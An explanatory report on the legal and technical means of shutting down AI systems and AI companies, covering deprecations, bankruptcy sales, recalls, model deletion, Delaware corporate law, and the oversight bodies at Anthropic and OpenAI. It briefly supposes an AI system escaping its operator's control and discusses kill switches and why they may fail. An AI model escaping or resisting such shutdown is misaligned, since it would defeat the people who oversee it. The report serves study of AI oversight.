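# Who can force an AI system or AI company to shut down, and on what evidence

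## What winding down an AI system or company means

Winding down means bringing an AI system's deployment, or the company that runs it, to an orderly end. Either can happen without the other. For example, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, is operating as before, but on November 30, 2026 it switched off Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the platforms it operates, two months after warning developers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to the old model now fail and customers should move to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

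The chatbot company Character.ai may close while its AI models keep running under a new owner. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that it had filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure in which a company in financial trouble reorganises or sells its assets under a court's supervision. On December 2, the company announced the winner of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC is to take over the brand, the apps and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and to keep the platform running. Adult users would keep their accounts and chat histories, but the sale excludes the accounts of under-18s. A hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8, and the judge's approval would leave the bankrupt company without its main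 business.

### Models, weights and deployments

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the files costs almost nothing compared with training. Deploying a model means loading its weights onto servers, connecting them to an app or an API (an interface through which other firms' software sends requests), and giving users access. One model can have many deployments at once, run by different operators.

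*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a hospital does with a diagnostic system it has bought. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as chatting with a bot at home, are not deployers.

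How hard a model is to stop depends mostly on where its weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users only send requests, so stopping it can be easy. *What even is an AI kill switch?* cites Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. But the developer does not always decide when a hosted model is shut down. Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Google's cloud that Google itself manages set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that Anthropic has retired on its own platforms may still be running on theirs.

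Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot shut down the copies. Many cases fall between full developer control and published weights. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's unpublished weights, adapts the model and runs it on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where a copy might run are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

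### The ladder of outcomes

"Shutting down" can mean at least seven different things, which form a rough ladder from mild to severe.

The mildest form of winding down is restricting a function while the rest of the system runs. Waymo, the robotaxi company, took its cars off freeways in 2026 until it could find and address the causes of a series of driving problems. It began sending them back on June 25, after it had started updating the software, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator.

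Suspension stops the whole system temporarily. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026 after a US government order, and both are active again.

Withdrawal takes a system off the market so that no new use can begin. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from one channel, the ChatGPT app. By the company's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The API did not change, as OpenAI (2026) had announced, so other firms' products could go on using the model.

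A recall applies to copies already in use. The EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. US vehicle law uses the term more loosely. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) registered a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The cars did not have to be returned, and Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather limits while it worked on a final remedy.

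Deletion destroys a model's weights. Clarifai, a US facial-recognition firm, received about three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. In April 2026 it told a member of Congress that it had deleted every model trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Lawyers call compulsory deletion algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook data illegally, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The legal study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces how enforcers elsewhere adopted the remedy and broadened it. It is unclear whether the FTC will keep using it. Commissioner Mark Meador has described such deletions as among "the more extreme measures" but has not ruled out any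 option, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

Ordinary retirement is much weaker than deletion. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could bring old models back. The promise does not cover what happens to the weights if the company ends.

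The last two outcomes concern the company. Dissolution ends its existence as a legal person. A start-up whose shareholders vote to dissolve it ceases to exist, even if it sold its model to a rival the month before. Liquidation turns what the company owns into money, pays the creditors and distributes anything left. Dissolution comes before or after liquidation, depending on the jurisdiction. Aescape, which made AI massage robots, is a recent case of liquidation. The original company is going through an assignment for the benefit of creditors, a procedure outside the bankruptcy courts in which a third party sells the assets and pays the debts. Athletech News reported that a new company, Aescape Recovery Inc., owns the technology and the hardware, and that a spokesperson described the business as continuing to expand.

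The ladder measures severity better for the company than for the AI. Liquidation is about the worst thing that can happen to a firm, but it may leave the model untouched, so bankrupting the owner of a dangerous system may not shut the system down. Buyers frequently take over distressed AI businesses as going concerns, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*.

### The right, the means and the duty

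Shutting down an AI system or company requires three things, which different parties often hold. Someone must have the legal right to order the shutdown, which may come from a statute, a company's charter or a contract. Someone must have the technical means to carry it out, usually called a "kill switch". And whoever receives the order must have a duty to obey it, since they could otherwise treat it as a request.

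Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe points where an AI system could be stopped, from the hardware up to the communications network, and note that whoever controls one of them may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Even where the means are obvious, as with cutting off electricity, the legal right to use them may be missing. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Clear legal authority would not guarantee a shutdown either, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

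The legal scholar Oren Perez has tried to measure which piece is usually missing. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), he had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained involved no stop. Where no usable stop existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four cases out of five, and technical in the rest. The sample includes only cases in which harm occurred, so it probably underrepresents stops that worked in time, and the 80% is not a failure rate for stops in general. The four-in-five figure is more informative because it suggests that better switches alone would have helped in a minority of the cases that lacked a usable stop.

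### The parties

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and work for it. Its owners, the shareholders, elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives. The executives or the board make most decisions to stop an AI product, and they need nobody's permission and no particular evidence. Shareholders usually act through the board and can seldom shut down a product themselves. Directors of an ordinary company mainly consider shareholders' interests. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that several AI developers have chosen, directors must also weigh a public purpose written into the charter. Some developers also have trustees, who hold powers, such as a say in choosing directors, to serve a stated purpose rather than to profit themselves.

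A loan agreement normally contains covenants, promises that, if broken, may let the lender demand early repayment. If the borrower defaults, a lender with a claim on particular assets can seize and sell them. Aescape's technology passed to its new owner through a foreclosure sale of this kind.

An AI company may depend on suppliers for computing power, chips or the model itself. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* discusses the case of a bankrupt company whose main asset is access to someone else's model, under a contract that restricts its transfer. The model's supplier can in practice close such a business by ending one agreement. Customers can also leave if their contracts allow it, and some have rights that continue if their supplier fails. According to Baker Donelson, a customer with a licence to secret model weights can probably keep using them after the licensor goes bankrupt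 in the US, but a licence framed as access to a service may give weaker protection.

Regulators and courts act from outside the company. A regulator can use only the powers that legislation gives it. A court can order a party to stop, and a bankruptcy judge can refuse a sale. In the Character.ai case, state regulators are objecting to the sale ahead of the hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company also faces state investigations and private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

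Employees and affected outsiders usually have no formal right to force a shutdown. They can complain, resign, go to the press, or sue after the fact. In late 2025 the school district of Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, after Waymo had said that its software updates fixed the problem. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times, but it could only ask. NHTSA then demanded more details by a January deadline, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

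### Five questions about any power to stop

Five things need to be settled for each right: who holds it, what evidence it requires, how fast it works, what it stops, and who can reverse it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that current proposals for AI kill switches leave several of these dangerously unclear.

Who holds the kill switch matters because companies and governments have different incentives. In Hall's article, Vermeer doubts that companies would use one, even where it is trivial to build, because they would lose money and fall behind competitors. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese business site's analysis of a US bill, warns that a state with sole control of the switch could use it for commercial rivalry, information control or geopolitics.

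Deciding how much evidence to require before a shutdown involves a tradeoff between two errors. Waiting for proof may mean stopping the system only after the harm is done, while acting on suspicion may shut down an acceptable system, along with any hospitals or payment systems that rely on it. The triggers in the US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, include at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in losses. Huxiu objects that a switch used only after that much harm manages disasters rather than preventing them. But a switch triggered by every anomaly would cut off essential services by mistake. No evidence standard (the strength of proof that the law or contract demands) removes both errors. With the same information, making one rarer generally makes the other more common.

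The time it takes to restrict or retire an AI system varies widely. Waymo restricted its cars on flood-prone roads on April 20, 2026, and its safety board decided on a formal recall four days later, according to a further NHTSA report (2026). Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo-app company Everalbum 90 days to destroy models built on illegally collected data. Any of these may be fast enough for a privacy violation, but only Waymo's initial restriction would be much use against a system doing damage by the hour.

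Switching off a model does not recall a payment or an instruction that it has already sent to another system. Cutting off a whole data center to stop one agent also stops everyone else's work there. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident.

A mistaken shutdown does less harm if it can be reversed. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once before 2026, and restored it after users complained. Because the weights still existed, the mistake, if it was one, was easy to correct. A power that is this easy to undo can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a power to destroy. Official orders can also be undone, sometimes for reasons unrelated to any new facts about the system. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. According to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor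 and Feldman, 2026), the FTC concluded that the case unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the new administration's policy. If the order had required Rytr to delete a model and Rytr had complied, setting it aside would not have restored the weights, and someone would have had to train the model again.

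## What shareholders can force

Shareholders can rarely close an AI company without its directors' cooperation. In Delaware, where many large US technology companies are incorporated, the directors must start the process of dissolving a company unless every stockholder entitled to vote agrees to it.

### Dissolving a Delaware corporation

The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* sets out the steps for dissolving a company under section 275 of the state's General Corporation Law. A majority of the whole board must first adopt a resolution that dissolution is advisable. The board then calls a meeting of stockholders, normally with 10 to 60 days' notice under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock must approve, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If holders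 of 80% of the voting stock attend, more than 62.5% of their votes must be in favor. The company then files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State.

No one has to prove anything to dissolve a company this way. The directors need only judge that dissolution is advisable, even if the company is solvent and its product harmless. Their resolution may also let them abandon the dissolution after the stockholders have approved it.

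A dissolved corporation continues to exist for at least three years so that it can sell property, pay creditors, defend lawsuits and distribute what remains, but it may not carry on its old business. A dissolved AI developer would therefore have to stop selling its service, but it could still sell the model's weights.

Stockholders can start a dissolution without the board only if all those entitled to vote consent in writing. That is practical for a start-up with two founders and one investor, but in a listed company, whose shares change hands every day, a single refusal or unanswered letter blocks it. Even an investor with 99% of the votes could not start a dissolution alone, and would have to replace the directors first. In the UK, by contrast, shareholders can put a company into voluntary winding up without a board resolution if three-quarters of the votes cast at a general meeting are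 in favour.

Delaware makes an exception for joint ventures with two equal owners. If they cannot agree on whether to continue, either can petition the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to end the venture, unless their charter or contract rules this out. The petitioner does not have to show misconduct. The court may dissolve the company unless the owners file an agreed plan within three months and carry it out within a year.

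### Shares with extra votes

Founders often keep shares that carry more votes than those they sell to the public, and majorities under Delaware law are counted in votes. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold another 10 million shares with ten votes each. Each group has 100 million votes, so the founders have half the votes with about 9% of the equity. More generally, if all other shares carry one vote, a holder of shares with *k* votes each needs 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity to reach half the votes.

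These founders could not approve a dissolution alone, because half the votes is not a majority, but they could block one even if every other stockholder supported it. They would usually win director elections outright, because those depend on the votes cast. If holders of 80% of the ordinary shares voted, the founders would have 100 million of 180 million votes, or 56%.

Outside investors, even acting together, cannot dissolve Alphabet or Meta or replace either company's board against the founders' wishes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, 45% of the shares have no vote. The ten-vote shares, held almost entirely by insiders, make up 6.9% of the stock and carry 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Meta's founder controls 60.8% of the votes, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

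### Replacing the directors

Where founders do not have such control, stockholders can try to elect a board that will do what they want. They need votes, but no particular evidence. Under the Delaware Code's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If a company goes 13 months without an annual election, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

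Acting between annual meetings is harder. Stockholders can call a special meeting only if the company's charter or bylaws let them, and the charter may forbid them to act by written consent. Some companies elect only part of the board each year, so replacing a majority can take two annual meetings. New directors could withdraw a product the day they take office, though a later board could bring it back. They could also propose dissolution.

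Investors do use this power. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) lists four board elections with rival slates. Activist investors won at the payments company WEX and the supermarket chain Ingles, and lost at Daily Journal and Peoples Financial. At Tredegar, a manufacturer, a member of the founding family with 19.6% of the stock called for the company to sell both its remaining businesses and leave the stock market. Two directors then received only 32% and 35% support. These disputes were at ordinary businesses, and none concerned the safety of an AI system.

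### Shareholder proposals on AI

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Most are requests that the board may decline even if they pass. For example, PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a proposal that asked Meta for an annual report on the risks of using outside data improperly in its AI. The proposal won 9.93% of the votes, but even a majority would not have obliged Meta to publish the report.

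Shareholder proposals on AI have become more common, but support for them has fallen. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, their number reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Glass Lewis found that average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table gives results from the 2026 meetings, from Glass Lewis and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
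|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centers affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.2% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Formal AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% |
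| Amazon | A worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% |

None of these proposals asked a company to suspend or withdraw an AI system. Founders' votes explain only part of the low support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* recalculates the results without the shares that carry ten votes each, assuming their holders cast all of them as the board recommended. Support for equal voting rights rises from 31% to an estimated 96%, but the most popular AI proposal, which asked for no more than a report, still gets only 38% of outside investors' votes.

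Shareholder proposals of any kind rarely pass. About 7% of those voted on in the 2026 season won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Fewer are also reaching the ballot. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) reports 334 votes in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier.

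A check on companies that exclude shareholder proposals also weakened in 2026. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether they could exclude a proposal. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the staff agreed to five of the exclusions. For the 2026 season, the staff largely stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude came to a vote.

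### Going to court

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if they believe its directors are failing to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million of shares is enough, so a single wealthy investor in a large listed AI developer could qualify. In an unlisted developer worth $10 billion, the plaintiffs would need about $200 million of stock.

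Such a suit is much harder to win than to bring. Directors meet the standard if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Evidence that a model is dangerous would probably not be enough. Minutes showing that the directors approved its launch without looking at the safety tests would be more useful. Stockholders with a proper purpose can demand board records, and can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. Section 367 does not give stockholders the right to shut anything down, even if they win. Members of the public cannot sue under it unless they own enough stock.

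Shareholders' power also depends on the state where a company is incorporated. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that recent legal changes in Delaware and Texas protect insiders from other shareholders. Texas now lets companies bar anyone without a very large stake from suing insiders.

A court can also step in when a company cannot govern itself. Under section 226 of Delaware's corporation law, any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian in three situations:

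- The stockholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors.
- The directors are too divided to act, the stockholders cannot end the split, and it threatens the business with irreparable injury.
- The company has abandoned its business and has not taken steps to dissolve within a reasonable time.

The petitioner has to prove deadlock or abandonment of the business, and danger to outsiders is not a ground for appointing a custodian. The custodian normally has to keep the business going, unless the company has already abandoned it or the court orders otherwise. If a board split evenly over whether to switch off a model and a petition succeeded, the model would probably keep running while the custodian resolved the deadlock.

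In the UK, section 122(1)(g) of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court wind up a company if it considers this "just and equitable". Shareholders usually succeed by proving that personal relations have broken down in a small company whose members expected to run it together. In the leading case, *Ebrahimi v Westbourne Galleries* (1972), a father and son had used their votes to remove the third shareholder of a carpet business from its board. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the winding-up order. A court can refuse if the petitioner is unreasonably ignoring another remedy, such as a fair offer for the shares. Investors in a listed AI developer could hardly claim such a personal understanding with its other owners.

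### Zillow's home-buying business

The best-documented closure of a business built on an algorithm, that of Zillow Offers, did not require a court order or a stockholder vote. In 2018 the US property site Zillow began using pricing algorithms to buy homes, which it repaired lightly and resold. The business depended on forecasting what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home.

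Zillow missed in both directions, making 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021 and expecting to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. On its earnings call that November (Zillow, 2021), its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company could have blamed freak events, adjusted its models and pressed on, but he thought it naive to assume such events would not recur. Only about 10% of serious sellers had accepted Zillow's offers anyway.

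On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow had paused new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow’s flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push* (2021), the board decided on the morning of November 2 to close the business. Zillow's shares fell 23% the next day.

In its announcement, Zillow (2021) reported a $304 million write-down on homes it had overpaid for and said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2022) later told shareholders that the home-buying segment had ended the year with a pre-tax loss of $881 million. The company kept buying homes it had already committed to and still had about 10,000 at the end of the year. But they were selling faster and for more than it had predicted, and it now expected the wind-down to bring in more cash than it cost.

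### Shareholders as a safety check

Zillow is close to the most favorable case for relying on shareholders to stop a failing algorithm. The company bought the homes itself, so its forecasting errors appeared in its own accounts within months. The outsiders most directly affected were the sellers it overpaid, and they gained. If a chatbot harms a teenager or helps a criminal, most of the loss falls on people outside the company, and the company's revenue may keep growing.

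Even shareholders who care about such harm have little reason to act on that concern. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and take the money. Directors who want to keep control may adopt the harmful policy themselves before a bidder appears.

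Harm to others can eventually hurt shareholders too, as victims sue, customers leave and the share price falls. This gives investors a reason to watch for danger early, but the pressure can be slow and can concern something other than that harm. Zillow's investors are suing over what the company told them about its home-buying business, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* puts the trial in September 2027, almost six years after that business closed. Opendoor, a rival home buyer, agreed to pay $39 million over claims that it misled investors about its pricing algorithm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). These suits discourage companies from hiding poor performance from shareholders, but they do not compensate anyone else whom an algorithm has harmed.

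Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose at most their $50 billion. An investor who owns a slice of the whole stock market would bear more of the damage through other holdings, but usually has only a small share of the votes. Shareholders are therefore a better check on AI products that lose money than on profitable ones that might cause a catastrophe.

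### The case for closing voluntarily

Some people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction want a frontier developer to close voluntarily and announce that it does not know how to make its product safe. Developers often answer that a less careful rival would take their place. Supporters of closure reply that governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that other developers would see that restraint is possible. Closing would also end the company's safety research, which supporters consider a small loss. The company could instead stop building stronger models and spend its remaining money on that research.

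Dissolving the company requires a majority of the outstanding votes, which would be hard to get because most of the owners invested to make a profit. Their opposition is less of an obstacle to stopping the training of new models or withdrawing existing ones, since the board can normally make those decisions alone. Directors of a public benefit corporation would be on fairly safe legal ground if they had studied the risks and had no conflict of interest.

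Making the decision last is harder. Stockholders could elect new directors who would restart the work with the same weights, although at some developers, including Anthropic, trustees also help choose the board. Employees and business partners can also resist. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts how pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought back OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in 2023. Even if the company stayed closed, rivals could hire its researchers and take over its customers.

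A developer could ask for its owners' consent much earlier, before they invest. Delaware lets a company's charter set a date on which the company dissolves without a further vote. Investors would then know the terms when they bought their shares. But a fixed date does not depend on evidence, so the company would dissolve even if its products were safe.

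## Trusts and foundations that oversee AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body with a public purpose some of the power that shareholders normally hold. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints all of them, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. There is no public account of either body shutting down a system already in use, though OpenAI's committee has twice formally asked for a release to be delayed.

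### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In most trusts, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set up the trust, and the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust that shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

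The trust holds a single share of Class T stock. The share earns no dividends and has no claim on the company's assets, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the company's offering closed, confirms that the trust keeps this right after the company is listed. Class T stock has no vote on most other matters.

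Anthropic's trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 2026: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid conflict with its management.

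Anthropic's trustees can replace a director without proving that a model is dangerous, but they cannot order a shutdown themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, which include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. If the trust has only a right to notice, it would have to block decisions through the directors it elects.

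It is also unclear who could make the trustees act. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The company and its stockholders would lose money if the trustees stopped a profitable model, so they have much less reason to sue the trustees for being too lax than for being too strict.

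### From the trustees to a stopped model

If the directors agree that a model should go offline, they can instruct management without involving the trust. The trust's power matters when the directors refuse. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step would take in that case.

| Step | Who acts | Fastest plausible time | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the model should stop | Trustees | 1–2 days | They have other jobs and depend largely on the company for information |
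| Replace directors who disagree | Trustees, using the Class T share | 1 day, if candidates are ready | Finding people who are qualified and willing |
| Order the stop | Board majority | 1–2 days | A split board |
| Switch off the model | Anthropic's staff | Hours | Copies on other companies' cloud services |

The whole process might take three to five days if the trustees had replacements waiting, but they might not. The director Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and according to loops the trust had still not filled his seat in early October.

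That vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority on the board. The trust has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the other three want to keep a model running, all four of the trust's directors must vote to stop it. With one of their seats empty, the vote would have been three to three, and under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would usually have broken the tie.

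The trust may also get too little warning. An earlier version of the charter gave it five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Five days is enough to call a board meeting, but probably not to recruit new directors, brief them on the model and have them vote.

New directors could lawfully stop a model on evidence well short of proof. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they would break the law if they ignored the cost to investors, even if a trustee expected them to. The directors could also later reverse their decision to stop the model by a simple majority vote.

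### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's listing created a second centre of power next to the trust. The company closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026). It now has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes along with their votes:

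| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
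| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders' single Class F share decides almost everything that stockholders vote on, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute its voting power. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders decide. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

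In 2023 Anthropic said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power. The charter of September 2026 contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

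The S-1 followed in late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust without outside investors, though neither group could do so alone. This is a serious weakness in the trust as a check on management, because the founders are among the people it is meant to restrain, and most of the staff work for them. But employees may not side with the founders. If they agreed with the trustees that a model was dangerous, they could protect the trustees by withholding their votes.

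### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so two state governments have a say in how it is run. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to benefit usually cannot sue it, so US states let their attorneys general hold charities to their purposes. An attorney general can investigate, sue directors who misuse charitable assets and ask a court to remove them. Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of both states before reorganising its business.

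The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise in October 2025 in return for commitments, which are set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the commitments.

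The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It also has a contractual right to approve company actions relating to safety and security. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have no comparable rule, so OpenAI's system is stricter on paper.

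The committee does not have to meet any published evidence standard, so it can act on suspicion. A delay takes effect at once because nobody is using the model yet. The committee's powers are less certain after release, because a power to halt releases does not obviously include a power to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of users. The right of approval might cover withdrawal, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as relating to safety and security.

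If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could enforce its contract or replace the company's directors. The attorneys general could go to court over the commitments. They meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, and California's can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its own shares. But a lawsuit could take months, and an attorney general can decline to bring one. Outsiders can write reports and ask for action, as Not For Private Gain has done.

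### How OpenAI has kept the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five, presumed compliant with eight and potentially noncompliant with three. It rated compliance as partial for one commitment and uncertain for another, and the deadlines for the other two had not passed. The eight presumptions offer little reassurance, because most of them mean only that the reviewers found no public evidence of a breach. The table shows the grades most relevant to stopping a model.

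| Commitment | Grade | Reviewers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Its chair testified that it had asked for delays |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety questions | Potentially noncompliant | Incidents over the past year cast doubt on it |
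| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had named nobody; the deadline was late October |

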